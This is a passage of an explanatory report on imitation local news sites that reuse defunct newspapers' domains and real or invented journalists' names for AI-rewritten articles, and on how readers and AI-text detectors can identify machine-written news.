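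*Scaled content abuse* means producing many pages mainly to manipulate search rankings rather than to help readers. Google's rule against it applies whether software or people write the pages, so Google doesn't have to prove that a site used AI, which can be hard. It does have to judge the articles' purpose and value, and an operator can argue that readers wanted the information, such as whether Messi would attend the ceremony.

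Google's rule against *site reputation abuse* covers outside material that a website hosts to exploit the site's good standing. Google's example was an educational site that hosted another company's reviews of payday loans. The rule is the most relevant one for a publisher that leases out a section of its site. It has also been the most controversial, because many legitimate newspapers earn money from shopping guides and coupons supplied by partners. In November 2025 the European Commission opened an investigation into whether Google was unfairly demoting news publishers under this rule.

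These rules may not clearly cover a buyer who takes over a working newspaper's site. The domain never expired, so the first rule doesn't clearly apply. The buyer owns the site, so its articles are not outside material in the ordinary sense. The remaining rule, on scaled content, depends most on judgement. Brown Brothers Media bought its sites while they were still running. The same may be true of the four Philadelphia-area domains, although nobody has shown how their operators got them.

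The Brown Brothers case suggests that enforcement was weak in 2026. Most of the network's traffic seemed to come from Google, and its articles often appeared at the top of "For You", the personalised list in Google News. The sites published many slight variations on the same story under long, emotional headlines, which pushed real journalism further down. When Harrison Dupré and Christian approached Google during their reporting, it sent a generic comment and didn't seem to take lasting action until after they published.

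One case can't show how often Google catches such sites, because those it removes early never grow large enough for anyone to investigate. But this network was publishing thousands of articles a month and appearing at the top of a Google product, where Google should have found it most easily. It's unclear whether the company behind the network stopped publishing because of pressure from Google or embarrassment.

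Even effective enforcement might do little to deter an operator with hundreds of domains. If Google removes one site from its results, the operator loses that site's search traffic and most of the value of its links, but the other domains can still earn money. More newspapers also close every year. At least 2,500 American newspapers shut between 2005 and June 2022, according to a New York Times report that Twin Cities Business cited.

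### Chatbots and search summaries

People increasingly get news from chatbots and from the AI-written summaries above search results. These tools may use an imitation newspaper's articles as sources, so the paper can reach people who never open its site. The answers may omit details that would have made a reader suspicious, such as an odd photograph or a page full of casino links.

NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) offers some evidence on how well chatbots and search engines judge their sources. NPR and researchers from NewsGuard wrote 30 questions based on false stories that China, Iran and Russia had promoted, all of which first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026. They put the questions to popular chatbots, including ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, and to the largest search engines. The chatbots did surprisingly well, but the summaries at the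 top of search results were less reliable, though this varied between products.

The result may not apply to local news. Journalists and fact-checkers often write about foreign propaganda, so a chatbot that searches the web can find articles that contradict it. Few people would write a correction to a false story about a zoning vote in Hopewell. If the local paper has closed, or its archive has disappeared, the imitation site could be the only source the chatbot finds.

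Chatbots also threaten the sites' income. Someone who reads a chatbot's answer without opening the page doesn't see its advertisements, so an operator that depends on advertising would earn nothing from that reader. Operators that sell paid placements could lose less income, because a business might pay to have its name in articles that chatbots draw on.

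## How such sites produce articles and authors

Journalists have documented how several other operators get articles and author names for sites without reporters. These accounts show what is possible, but they are not evidence of how the four Philadelphia-area sites work.

### How software turns one story into another

A program first checks other news sites, police press releases or videos of government meetings and copies anything new. This can happen quickly. Indicator's *This AI-generated podcast network publishes 11,000 episodes a day* analysed more than 100 episodes from seven of the network's shows. The episodes often reused facts, structure and even phrases from news outlets' articles, and many came out within minutes of the originals.

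A language model then rewrites the text. The operator can write one instruction, such as to write a new headline and put the same facts in different words, and the software attaches it to every story. Journalists call these tools "spinners". Older ones mostly swapped words for synonyms, which left the original sentences recognisable. A language model can also change the order and structure of the text, so an editor who searches for a sentence from the original may not find the copy.

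Finally, publishing software adds a picture, category and byline, then posts the article. In most such software, the author is an entry in a list, so a former reporter who is still on the list is as easy to pick as a current one.

None of this requires much money or skill. Nicholas de Leon, a journalist in Arizona, runs the Tucson Daily Brief with a few hundred lines of code for less than $40 a month, according to TWiT's *Building an AI-Driven Local Newspaper*. He discloses the automation, and a person reviews what the software writes.

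People choose the sources, write the instructions and may check the articles before publication. Outsiders can rarely tell how much checking they do. Former insiders at Brown Brothers Media told Harrison Dupré and Christian that the company fired a large share of its writers in 2024 as it adopted AI.

Errors can enter at each step. The collecting program can pick up a story about the wrong place, and the publishing software can attach the wrong author or date. The rewriting step can change the meaning. A language model working from one article cannot phone an official or read a document that the article only summarises, so it can easily make an uncertain statement sound settled when rephrasing it.

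In January 2024 Miami New Times, an alternative newspaper, reported that prosecutors would not charge a police officer who had killed Jaime Robles during a hotel raid in 2022. Officers had been looking for an armed-robbery suspect who was staying in Robles's room. Hoodline, a network of local sites that publishes AI-written articles, produced its own version, which described Robles as "mistakenly identified as connected" to the robbery. But prosecutors wrote in their memo that the suspect had kept a gun in the room and used Robles's car, and that police were investigating whether Robles was involved. His family denied that he was. Miami New Times' *Robo-Reporting* pointed out that it was unclear how Hoodline had reached its conclusion.

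An editor who read only the rewritten article would probably not have noticed the problem, because the sentence is clear and plausible. Catching it required comparing the article with the original or the memo, which takes time, and the writing is automated mainly to save time. If the original outlet later corrects a mistake, the copy will also keep that mistake unless the software goes back to check.

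### The South Florida Standard

The South Florida Standard is the most useful case to study because reporters found the person behind it and he answered some of their questions. Payne (2026) investigated the Standard for the news site Florida Trib, together with the podcast Question Everything, in *The rise and fall of an AI-driven ‘local news outlet’*.

The Standard published about three stories a day, including weekends, and four on Easter Sunday. Its editor-in-chief was "Sofia Delgado", a bilingual mother of two from Hialeah, a city near Miami. Her biography listed more than 15 years' experience covering South Florida politics, according to PetaPixel's *These Reporters Working at Local Florida News Website Were Actually AI-Generated* (2026). Her colleagues included sports reporter DJ Lattimore and technology reporter Marcus Vega. AI had generated the photographs and biographies. Most of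 the staff had no professional history outside the site, apart from a few social media profiles with no posts or followers.

The articles covered serious subjects, such as the state budget and deaths linked to neglect in state mental hospitals. Much of the material seemed to come from Florida Politics, a site run by Peter Schorsch, and AI had reworded it. The Standard's administrators said they had not intended to plagiarise. Schorsch told Payne that several sites were reusing his work this way, and that bots sometimes copied so much at once that they overwhelmed his site and kept readers out.

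Payne first contacted the administrators by email. They replied but would not identify themselves. They wrote that AI had randomly generated every name on the site and that any match with a real person was a coincidence. They also said they were building the site's standing with search engines to sell it to a domain investor.

The reporters then asked Casey Frechette, who teaches journalism at the University of South Florida and has long experience in web development, to examine the site's source code, the publicly viewable text that a browser downloads to display a page. Frechette found that the Standard shared code with two other sites, the Charleston Sentinel and the San Francisco Download, and he was "99% confident" that one operator managed all three. The code also contained links to The Discoverability Company, a Philadelphia firm that helps clients improve the search results for their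 names.

Its founder, Drew Chapin, acknowledged responsibility when a reporter questioned him. His admission strengthens the evidence from the site's code, since a link there could also have come from a contractor or a shared template.

Chapin said he had set up 17 similar sites, with more than 3,500 web pages and 44,000 visitors in total. He would not list them all, but they included sites about New Jersey politics and local news in Philadelphia. No source connects him to centraljersey.com or the three Pennsylvania sites, and the three sites that Payne named appear to have been new titles rather than old newspapers' addresses.

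He described the project as a six-month "experiment" to learn how sites gain authority on local subjects and why his clients' unwanted search results were so persistent. The traffic supports the idea that he wasn't after advertising money. By his figures, each page drew about 13 visitors. If each visitor opened one page and advertising paid $5 per thousand views, the 17 sites would have earned about $220 in total.

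Other parts of the account fit the evidence less well. Archived copies show that the San Francisco Download was running in 2023, so at least one site was much older than six months. The names were also very unlikely to be random. At least nine "reporters" across the three sites shared names with people accused or convicted of fraud or conspiracy. At some points in 2023, every reporter on the San Francisco Download's homepage shared a name with someone convicted of fraud. One of these namesakes was Chapin himself, who had pleaded guilty to defrauding investors in 2021. The reporters' subjects sometimes matched their namesakes' crimes too. One reporter who covered cars had the same name as a person convicted of selling Ferraris that did not exist.

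A better explanation is that someone chose the names to create new search results for them. Chapin advised people with convictions to publish fresh material about themselves, which would push old news stories down in the search results. A byline on what looks like a news site would serve that purpose. Chapin would neither confirm nor deny that any particular person was a client, so this explanation is an inference. The matching names also don't show that those people knew about the sites.

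Chapin showed a reporter how an AI assistant, given a $10 domain and a short prompt, could produce a local news site in 15 minutes, complete with a mission statement, invented staff, email addresses and articles. He said the experiment had not worked very well, though, because search engines could distinguish a fake outlet from the New York Times. Brown Brothers Media, which bought established sites, got its articles to the top of Google News. Two cases are limited evidence, but they are consistent with the idea that an old newspaper's web address is worth more to an operator than the articles.

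After the Trib started asking questions, the administrators removed staff biographies and then took the site offline. Payne (2026) reported in *How we cracked the code on an AI-driven ‘local news outlet’* that by September 2026 the site's address redirected visitors to the Trib's investigation.

### Invented authors at Hoodline

Hoodline, which rewrote the Robles story, used invented authors more openly. It began in 2014 as a San Francisco neighbourhood news site with human reporters. Impress3 bought it in 2020, expanded it to cities across the United States and started filling it with AI-written articles in 2023. Gold described the results for CNN in 2024 in *A national network of local news sites is publishing AI-written articles*.

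At first the invented authors had photographs and biographies. One biography presented "Nina" as a long-time writer from the San Francisco Bay Area who covered food and technology. Hoodline later removed the photographs and biographies but kept the human names, adding a small "AI" badge beside them. At the company's request, the Internet Archive also deleted its copies of the old author pages. Zachary Chen, the head of Impress3, said that people were using outdated screenshots to misrepresent what the company now did.

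Chen said that Hoodline employed dozens of full-time editors who oversaw each article before publication, but the site's output makes it doubtful that they checked much. In Miami alone, four AI bylines published more than 100 stories between Monday 17 June and Saturday 22 June 2024, according to Miami New Times. One editor could skim them all in that time, but checking each against its sources would be close to a full-time job. Many were rewritten press releases and weather updates, which carry less risk than a story about a fatal shooting.

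Hoodline is unusual because its owner gave a reason for the human names. Chen said the company planned to turn its AI authors into newsreaders for short videos, who would need personal names. Peter Adams of the News Literacy Project, which teaches people to judge sources, told Gold that the badge was an "empty gesture toward transparency" because the site still imitated a newsroom staffed by journalists. The badge discloses the use of AI to attentive readers, but a human name beside it encourages readers to overlook it. These reports date from 2024, and it is unclear whether the video newsreaders ever appeared.

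### Real journalists' names at the Ashland Daily Tidings

The Ashland Daily Tidings was a newspaper in southern Oregon that dated from 1876. Its last owner, Rosebud Media, merged it into a sister paper and shut down in 2023. Almost immediately, a website with the Tidings name appeared at its old address and listed eight staff members. Ryan Haas, an editor at Oregon's public broadcaster OPB, started investigating after his own reporters found their stories on it.

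One of the eight was Joe Minihane, a real travel writer who lives in Britain. Stories under his name in his supposed first month included pieces on skiing on Mount Ashland, 15 restaurants in Roseburg and a beach on the Oregon coast. The trips for ten stories would have covered more than 1,200 miles, according to *AI slop is already invading Oregon’s local journalism*, an OPB investigation that InvestigateWest republished. Minihane had visited Oregon once, on holiday in Portland, and had never heard of the Tidings.

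Other names belonged to two writers for the Daily Mail in London and a sports reporter at a competing Oregon newspaper. Three of the journalists replied to OPB, and all said they had not known the site was using their names or images. Haas could not identify everyone on the list. Two had sparse social media profiles that suggested they lived in South Africa, and neither answered him. Some of the eight may have been real people who knew about the site or worked for it.

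The articles closely followed stories by OPB, the Oregonian, Ashland News and other local outlets, with new headlines and slightly different sentences. In the radio interview *Southern Oregon newspaper taken over by AI* (Van Wing, 2024), Haas said the site was publishing 250 to 400 articles a month. He inferred the use of AI from the simple, sometimes unclear writing and from the resemblance to the originals. He did not see the software or find the operator, so the evidence for stolen names is stronger than the evidence for AI use.

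The site listed Difference Media, a Christian music company in Texas, as its owner. A representative said the company owned no newspapers and had never heard of the Tidings. Lawyers for Rosebud's owner thought the operators were outside the United States, probably in China, but could not identify them.

When OPB started contacting the people on the list, more than half of their names disappeared from it and other names replaced them on existing articles, so the operators were paying attention. Google removed its advertisements from some pages, though the main page still carried them on 2 December 2024.

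Daily Tidings was still publishing in late June 2026, mostly under newer bylines. It listed about 550 articles since mid-January, or roughly 100 a month, well below the rate Haas reported. Its undated staff page, *Who We Are & Our Mission*, lists four columnists and still names Difference Media as the owner. The page also says that the site has no connection with the old newspaper and that any similarity in the names is "coincidental or historical". The similarity is not plausibly coincidental, since the site uses the newspaper's own address.

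### Former staff at The Unofficial Apple Weblog

The Unofficial Apple Weblog (TUAW) covered Apple from 2004 until its owner, AOL, closed it in 2015. In 2024 Yahoo sold the domain to Web Orange Limited, a Hong Kong advertising agency. The sale did not include the old articles, according to Engadget's *Apple blog TUAW returns as an AI content farm* (2024), so Web Orange rewrote them from copies in the Internet Archive. The company described this on the site as a way of preserving TUAW's history.

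It also put former writers' names back on the site. 404 Media's *A Beloved Tech Blog Is Now Publishing AI Articles* reported dozens of them, all with AI-generated photographs in place of their own. Christina Warren, who had left in 2009, found her name on more than 1,500 articles, some of them from 2004, three years before she joined.

*The Unofficial Apple AI Weblog* (2024), a collection of reactions to the site, includes comments by Adam Engst, who publishes the Apple newsletter TidBITS. Engst found a 2014 article in which the writer Steve Sande had described his favourite apps. The new version kept the first person but was credited to "Jeffrey Adams", so it presented Sande's favourites as those of an invented man. Engst also found modern headlines attached to very old articles. A person rewriting one article at a time would be unlikely to make that mistake, but software that matches thousands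 of headlines and texts could make it many times.

TUAW rewrote its new articles from those on current Apple news sites. Soon after MacRumors published an overview of a future iPhone, TUAW ran a nearly identical one, with images made by MacRumors' designer. MacRumors' *Apple Blog TUAW Returns With Stolen Graphics and AI-Generated Content* (2024) compared the result to text put through a thesaurus.

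Warren complained publicly on 9 July 2024. By the next day the site had replaced many of the real names with generic ones, changing hers to "Mary Brown", but had kept the photographs and biographies. MacRumors reported on 11 July that the AI-written articles were still there. Press coverage seems to have ended soon afterwards, so it is unclear how long the site lasted.

TUAW most closely resembles centraljersey.com. Both sites published new articles under former reporters' names beside photographs of other people. The Ashland site mostly used the names of journalists who had never worked for the newspaper.

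The TUAW case may also help explain the odd mixture on centraljersey.com, where Ken Downey Jr.'s biography was accurate but his photograph was wrong, and most of Andrew Martins's old articles had disappeared. A buyer that got the domain without the newspaper's files could have copied biographies from an archive, found other photographs and rebuilt only some of the articles. A faulty site migration could also explain all three facts. The terms of the sale, if there was one, would help to decide between these explanations.

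### Why use a real person's name?

No operator has explained why it used real journalists' names without permission. The operators of TUAW and the Ashland site did not answer reporters' questions, and Web Orange's statement about preserving the blog's history did not address the bylines. The motives below are therefore inferences.

One possible reason for reusing the names is search traffic. Warren called the reuse of her name an SEO scam, and AppleInsider's *Ad agency zombifies TUAW with AI copy* suggested that the writers' names might have helped the site rank in search results. Engst thought Web Orange had rewritten the archive to make old links to TUAW work again. That could also explain keeping the old author pages, but not adding new articles to them.

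Credibility is another reason to use real writers' names. A suspicious reader who looked up "Sofia Delgado" would have found almost nothing, whereas a search for Joe Minihane leads to a published author who has written for the Guardian and CNN. This probably works only on a quick check, since anyone who read Minihane's biography would wonder why he was reviewing restaurants in Roseburg. The names of former local reporters are more convincing because their careers fit the newspaper.

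The simplest motive for reusing real writers' names is convenience. An operator that takes over a newspaper's site, or copies it from an archive, also gets a list of authors it can use without effort. This fits centraljersey.com well, because it put Steven Bassin's name on articles about international football, though he had mostly covered high-school sport. An operator trying to exploit his reputation would probably have chosen a more suitable subject.

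Using real names is also riskier than inventing them, because real people can complain. Warren's complaint brought national coverage within days. TUAW and the Ashland site both then swapped names and continued publishing, so they didn't need the real ones. An operator who had followed those cases would have had good reason to avoid former reporters' names in 2026. That centraljersey.com used them suggests that its operator didn't know about the risk, didn't think it mattered or never looked closely at the author list.

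### Publishers that disclose their use of AI

Operators have a commercial reason to hide their use of AI. Felix Simon of the Reuters Institute at Oxford and Benjamin Toff of the University of Minnesota found that people trust news somewhat less when it is labelled AI-made. Simon told Gold that readers might also be less willing to pay for it. Some publishers that disclose their use of AI have still found an audience.

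Justin Evans, the founder and editor of South Shore News, a subscription site near Boston, uses Google's Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude to turn videos of public meetings into articles. By June 2026 the site had 350 paying subscribers, according to Kennedy's *How AI-generated local news coverage undermines those who are trying* (2026), which drew on Boston Globe reporting. About 3,000 other readers received free previews.

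A subscription costs $8 a month or $80 a year, so 350 subscribers would bring in between $28,000 and $33,600 a year. That would not pay for one full-time reporter at most newspapers, let alone enough to attend meetings in all 19 communities the site covers. This is Evans's main argument. The site says publicly that AI tools transcribe the meetings and draft the articles, and that a person then reviews and edits them. It acknowledges that the method is imperfect and invites readers to report mistakes, but argues that no traditional newsroom of its size could cover as many towns.

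The production chain resembles the one at the South Florida Standard, but the source is a town meeting, which is a public record, so Evans isn't taking another reporter's work. Readers can also watch the video to check an article. The software can still mistranscribe a name or overemphasize a minor remark, and a reviewer who did not attend the meeting may miss the error.

Kennedy called the decision to charge for this coverage "appalling". He worried mainly that a cheap AI service could harm local outlets that employ reporters, or stop new ones from starting. The South Shore Times, which uses human reporters, covers eight communities that overlap with Evans's area. Its publisher told Kennedy that it had about 38,000 visitors a month and 2,000 newsletter subscribers. So far there is a risk of harm but no evidence of it. Kennedy accepted that Evans was open about his methods and that some readers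 found the site useful.

Evans is also an elected member of the select board that governs the town of Whitman. That would create a conflict of interest for any editor who covered the town, whether or not they used AI.

Kennedy doesn't object to using AI to follow meetings. He pointed to the Midcoast Villager, a newspaper in Maine that uses it to monitor about 40 communities. The newspaper doesn't publish the software's summaries but gives them to reporters, who decide whether anything deserves a story. A reporter can then call the people involved to find out why a vote went the way it did, which a recording may not reveal. But the newspaper can publish only as many stories as its reporters have time to write.

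Patch, a national company that runs local news sites, operates on a much larger scale. In spring 2025 it announced AI-produced newsletters for as many as 30,000 communities. By March 2026 it was sending them to about 14,000 and had nearly a million subscribers, according to the Columbia Journalism Review's *Hyperlocal AI with a Million Subscribers* (2026). The software starts a newsletter as soon as one person in a community signs up. It fills each issue with links to other outlets' stories, event listings and posts from Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours.

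On those figures, the average community has only about 70 subscribers, far too few to support a human editor. Patch had already tried a smaller version in which people selected the items, but ended it in 2023 because it wasn't viable. Its chief executive, Warren St. John, described the new newsletters as a "utility" and "not the high church of journalism". He also argued that they help other publishers by sending them readers, and said that only two outlets in the country had opted out. A newsletter that links to a story treats the original outlet better than a site that rewrites the story under a false name.

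The newsletters make mistakes that a local editor would notice. St. John said readers wrote in several times a week to complain that an item was about the wrong Springfield. Liz Skalka, who wrote the CJR article, tried the edition for her own community, Frederick, Maryland. One recent issue led with a public meeting of an obscure panel on domestic violence and included nothing from the Frederick News-Post, which publishes six days a week. St. John said the omission was not deliberate.

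That omission weakens Patch's case more than the occasional wrong city does. A newsletter made of links is limited by the local reporting it finds, so it is likely to be weakest in places with no newspaper, where Patch says it is most useful. Patch is now developing a tool to summarise town meetings, which could supply some of the missing material. Unlike the newsletters, these summaries would go to the company's own journalists.

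## How to tell whether a news site is machine-written

Binswanger and Comber-Wilen asked how Philadelphians could tell these sites from real local news. Anyone with an email account and a search engine can often show that a site gives false information about its writers, but it usually takes other methods to show that a language model wrote the articles.

### Checking the people

The most reliable check is to ask the person named in the byline, as Billy Penn did with three former reporters for the New Jersey papers. If that person denies writing the article, the byline is almost certainly false. Readers should find the writer's contact details outside the site, such as on a current employer's staff page, because the site's operator controls any address listed there. A lack of reply is weak evidence, since many real reporters ignore emails from strangers. A reporter who confirms writing an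 article could still have used AI to draft it.

Photographs and employment dates are nearly as useful, and a reader can check them without waiting for a reply. A reader can compare the portrait with one on another employer's site, or run a reverse image search for copies elsewhere on the web. If the search finds nothing, the picture could be AI-generated or an ordinary photograph that nobody else has published. The date printed on an article can be wrong, so the best evidence for dates is an article about a recent event, like the one on the 2026 Ballon d'Or under Steven Bassin's name.

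A genuine byline with a long history does not prove that a person wrote the text either. *DeGenTWeb* (Sichang Steven He, Govindan and colleagues, 2026) studied websites whose text comes mostly from language models. One site about employee benefits had used the same author name since before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and kept covering the same subjects, but its later posts were more formulaic and their median length fell from 474 words to 373.

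A working local newspaper normally names an editor, gives a street address and publishes corrections, because readers and advertisers need to reach it. But an operator can invent an editor or leave an old address in place, so these details are weaker evidence than phoning the office or visiting the address. The Ashland site in Oregon listed a Texas music company that had never heard of it. Reporting a small, real mistake is also a better test, because a specific correction shows that somebody reads complaints. The lack of a public AI policy is almost no evidence that a site is machine-written. Russell, Karpinska and colleagues found no such policy at 186 of the 200 newspapers they checked for *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025).

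### Checking the articles and the site

Searching for a distinctive sentence from a copied story may turn up the original. If a language model has reworded the story, quotations, names and figures are better search terms because the new version usually has to keep them. The publication times suggest which outlet had the story first. A match is evidence of copying but not of AI use, as with the text copied from Billy Penn.

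Operators occasionally leave direct evidence of AI in the text. On one site that He and Govindan examined, every car-maintenance guide published after ChatGPT's release began with a formatting marker that chatbots put before web-page code. Such a marker is stronger evidence than any detector score, but only for the pages where it appears.

Domain and company records can suggest who runs a site, but not how it produces articles. The advertising IDs in a page's source code are sometimes more informative. Google's AdSense service gives each publisher an ID, and two sites with the same ID send their advertising income to the same account. Of 2,093 sites in the *DeGenTWeb* study that had an AdSense ID or a referral code, 256 shared one with another site. If northeasttimes.com and centraljersey.com had the same ID, that would be good evidence of a common operator, but it would not show that AI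 wrote either site. More than a quarter of the groups with shared codes included sites that were not mostly machine-written.

The number of articles per author can show that the named person is not writing them all. The largest group with a shared ID consisted of 18 sites about subjects such as recipes and home life. Each site credited every article to one invented author with an AI-generated portrait, and these authors had between 8,358 and 26,316 posts each. Spread over every day since ChatGPT's release, the highest total is about 19 articles a day. An editor who uploads other people's work can also have a high count. A low count doesn't show that a person wrote the articles, because an operator can spread them across many names.

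### How AI-text detectors work

Detectors judge a text by its style. For *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Chavda and colleagues at the Pew Research Center (2026) used Open Pangram, a free version of a commercial detector. It identifies words, phrases and quirks that are more common in AI writing than in human writing. Its developers trained a small language model on labelled examples until it could separate the two kinds of text.

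Binoculars, another free detector, doesn't need labelled examples. It uses two language models to measure how surprising each word is, given the words before it. Models tend to choose likely words, so their writing contains fewer surprises than most people's. Some subjects are more surprising than others, so Binoculars corrects for this:

score = surprise of the actual words ÷ surprise expected if a language model had chosen them

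A low score suggests that a machine wrote the text.

A reader can also ask a general-purpose chatbot. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, correctly judged whether a human or an AI wrote the prose in only 55% of test documents. Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, was right on about 94% by the study's main measure, close to the best specialised detectors. It can also quote the passages behind its verdict for a reader to check. However, the researchers gave each model detailed instructions, and cheaper models did much worse.

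### How often detectors are wrong

A detector's false-positive rate is the share of human-written texts that it wrongly labels as machine-written. The best current detectors have very low rates. Desai and colleagues tested the commercial detector Pangram 4.1 on 9,687 human-written English documents, and it flagged none of them. Pangram missed about 3% of texts written entirely by AI. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon flagged one of the human-written documents.

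Employees of Pangram Labs helped write both that study and the newspaper study by Russell and colleagues, so results from other researchers are useful. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) tested Pangram and its rival GPTZero on 200 human texts and 200 AI texts, and neither made a mistake. However, only 50 of the human texts were news articles, and a detector that wrongly flags 5% of human-written news would still get all 50 right about 8% of the time.

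News sites like those in Philadelphia are also harder to test than most of these collections, because an operator may have a language model rewrite a story that a person reported for another outlet. In the tests by Desai and colleagues, the best general-purpose models detected 81% to 83% of texts in which a model had written up, rewritten or polished a person's ideas. Some misses depend on what counts as machine-written. In one collection, the lightest edits changed about 2% of the words, and many people wouldn't call the result machine-written.

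Labels such as "mixed" need more caution than a plain "AI" label. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested detectors on university application essays from before ChatGPT's release. GPTZero and Pangram rarely labeled those essays "AI", but the false-positive rate rose sharply when the researchers also counted "mixed" labels.

Machine writing is also harder to detect in short articles. On one set of texts, Binoculars missed 4% of machine writing at 256 tokens (the word fragments that language models process) and 20% at 128 tokens, or roughly 95 words. Many police notices and event listings are that short.

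Formulaic text can cause false alarms. He and Govindan found that their method wrongly flagged a site containing the Bible, because the Bible appears so often in training data that language models can easily predict its text. The method also wrongly flagged pages full of standard disclaimers. Local news also repeats wording, in weather reports and legal notices for example, so it could cause the same problem.

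A detector can also be right about the text and still mislead a reader about the newspaper. Aerts (2026), in *Nearly 50% of press releases are now AI-written*, reported for Pangram Labs that 48% of releases on the distribution service PR Newswire in June contained AI text, about double the share a year earlier. A detector may flag a newspaper that reprints such a release, even if the newspaper didn't use AI itself. Russell and colleagues found a similar case at the Calexico Chronicle in California, where an article that Pangram classified as human-written included a quotation that looked AI-generated. The reporter had probably received the quotation that way.

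Free detectors have trouble with text from new models. After the website company Wix changed its AI site builder in September 2026, He and Govindan used it to make 67 new sites. Their method, which relied on the free detector Binoculars, identified none of them as machine-written. In a separate check, Pangram correctly classified all 1,320 pages, half from the new Wix sites and half from human-written sites saved in 2014. A "human" result from Binoculars in late 2026 is therefore weak evidence that a person wrote the text.

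Even good detectors give different results on recent news. Desai and colleagues collected 1,000 American news and opinion articles from 10 and 11 November 2026, the day before Billy Penn published its investigation and the day it came out. Pangram labelled 188 of them as AI. Claude Opus 5.5 gave the same label to only 77% of those 188, while Claude Fable 5.2 did so for 95%. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a cheap model, flagged as AI more than a fifth of the articles that Pangram labelled human. Nobody knows for certain who wrote these articles, so the comparison can't show which detector was right.

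### What one flag means

A score such as "98% AI-generated" is easy to misread. Schnell (2026) asks in *Who Wrote This?* whether it means the probability that AI wrote the text, the probability that the author used AI at some stage, or the fraction of the text that resembles AI writing. The detector's accuracy alone doesn't determine any of these. The probability that AI wrote a flagged article also depends on how common machine-written articles are.

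Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 articles are machine-written and a detector catches 90% of them. The table shows the results at two false-positive rates.

| | 1% false positives | 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-written articles flagged | 90 | 90 |
| Human-written articles flagged | 9 | 45 |
| All flagged articles | 99 | 135 |
| Share of flagged articles that are machine-written | 91% | 67% |

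In the second case a third of the flags are wrong, even though the detector is right about 95% of human writing. The calculation for any other starting figures is:

probability = (m × c) ÷ (m × c + (1 − m) × f)

Here m is the share of articles that are machine-written, c is the share of those the detector catches, and f is the false-positive rate.

The two results depend heavily on the share of articles assumed to be machine-written. They would rise to 99% and 95% if that share were half, and fall to 48% and 15% if it were 1%. The assumed share should probably be higher for a site with proven false bylines than for an ordinary newspaper, since the site's operator has already misled readers about authorship. But nobody has measured how often such sites use AI, so any exact figure would be a guess.

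### Why it helps to test many articles

One flagged article on a large site is poor evidence that the site is machine-written, because anyone who tests enough articles will eventually get a false positive. At a 5% false-positive rate, testing 15 human-written articles would produce at least one flag 54% of the time. It would produce three or more only about 4% of the time, and ten would be extremely unlikely.

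This assumes that the errors are independent, meaning that a mistake on one article doesn't make a mistake on the next more likely. If so, and if either AI or a person wrote both articles, a second flagged article by the same author would raise the 67% in the table to 97%. In practice, errors tend to cluster. If a detector mistakes one human-written weather report for AI, it will probably do the same with the next 20 from the same template, so those 20 flags add little evidence to the first.

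Running an article through several detectors doesn't fully solve this. Schnell recounts an experiment in which seven older detectors wrongly flagged, on average, 61.3% of 91 essays by non-native English speakers. All seven flagged the same 18 essays. If their errors had been independent, they would have agreed on about three at most. Current detectors make far fewer mistakes, but Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, still decided that the errors of Pangram's commercial and free versions were too similar for the two to count as separate opinions.

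*DeGenTWeb* shows that testing more pages per site reduces errors, though most of the improvement comes from the first five pages. Using one page per site, the researchers missed 15.2% of mostly machine-written sites and wrongly flagged 0.7% of human ones. With 15 pages, those figures fell to 1.5% and 0.12%. The smaller gains after five pages would make sense if the remaining errors came from sites like the Bible one, where every page has the same problem.

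A reader could test northeasttimes.com by choosing about 15 articles at random, on different subjects and with different bylines. Each should have at least 200 words, not counting footers or text repeated elsewhere on the site. Checking 15 articles of 500 words would cost $3.75 at Pangram's standard price of five cents per 100 words.

Another useful check is to run the detector on real articles from the old newspaper, using copies that the Internet Archive saved before ChatGPT's release. If the detector flags many of those, it is unsuitable for that paper's style. In a similar comparison, He and Govindan looked at 883 older sites that they had classified as mostly machine-written. Binoculars flagged 5.4% of the pages from before ChatGPT and 65.3% of the later ones. A difference that large is hard to explain by house style, although a change of subject or writers could account for part of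 a smaller one.

### How much newspaper text is machine-written

Local papers with working newsrooms also publish AI text, so its presence on a site does not mean the site is a zombie site. Russell and colleagues collected 186,507 articles that 1,528 American newspapers published online between 15 June and 15 September 2025. Pangram 2.0 flagged 9.1% of the articles, 5.2% as AI-generated and the rest as mixed.

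To check for false alarms, the researchers ran the same detector on 5,029 opinion pieces from before December 2022, and it flagged five. If it made mistakes at that rate on the newer articles, about 170 of the roughly 17,000 flags would be wrong. But the opinion pieces came from the New York Times, the Wall Street Journal and the Washington Post, and the error rate could be higher for a small weekly's sports results.

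Pangram flagged 9.3% of articles at papers with a circulation below 100,000, compared with 1.7% at larger ones. The rate was above 15% at the chains Boone Newsmedia and CherryRoad Media and below 1% at Hearst. Weather stories were the most likely to look machine-written, and stories about crime and war were among the least likely.

The researchers examined 200 flagged articles, each from a different newspaper, and found that only seven disclosed the use of AI. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, a conference version of the study, reports that five of 100 articles had a disclosure.

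The Hudson Reporter, whose titles Richard Donnelly's company bought in 2018, was one of the 200 papers. The sample contained only articles that Pangram had flagged, so Pangram must have flagged at least one Hudson Reporter article from the summer of 2025. This is a reason to look more closely at Donnelly's other former titles, but it is a single flag, and it doesn't show who was running the Hudson Reporter's site by then.

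The researchers also found the Argonaut, which they described as an entirely AI-generated newspaper. All of its reporters' articles were labeled AI-generated, and the researchers could find no information about any of its staff. Together, these findings are stronger evidence than either would be alone.

Factual errors are another clue. The researchers found invented or unsupported claims in 41 of 100 articles labelled AI-generated and in five of 100 labelled human-written. Typical problems included made-up quotations and wrong dates. An article without such errors could still be machine-written, since the other 59 AI-labelled articles had none.

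The project has continued as the AI News Audit (2025). In June 2026 it added articles published up to 12 June and rescored the whole collection with Pangram 3.3, but the announcement gave no new national percentage. More recent estimates cover the whole web. Chavda and colleagues found significant signs of AI writing on 10% of English-language pages from July 2026. Visokay and colleagues estimated that about 24% of pages across all languages contained some AI-written or AI-edited text in August. Both teams used Open Pangram, but Visokay's team corrected for texts that detectors miss or wrongly flag, which could explain part of the gap.

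### Whether readers can tell, and whether they mind

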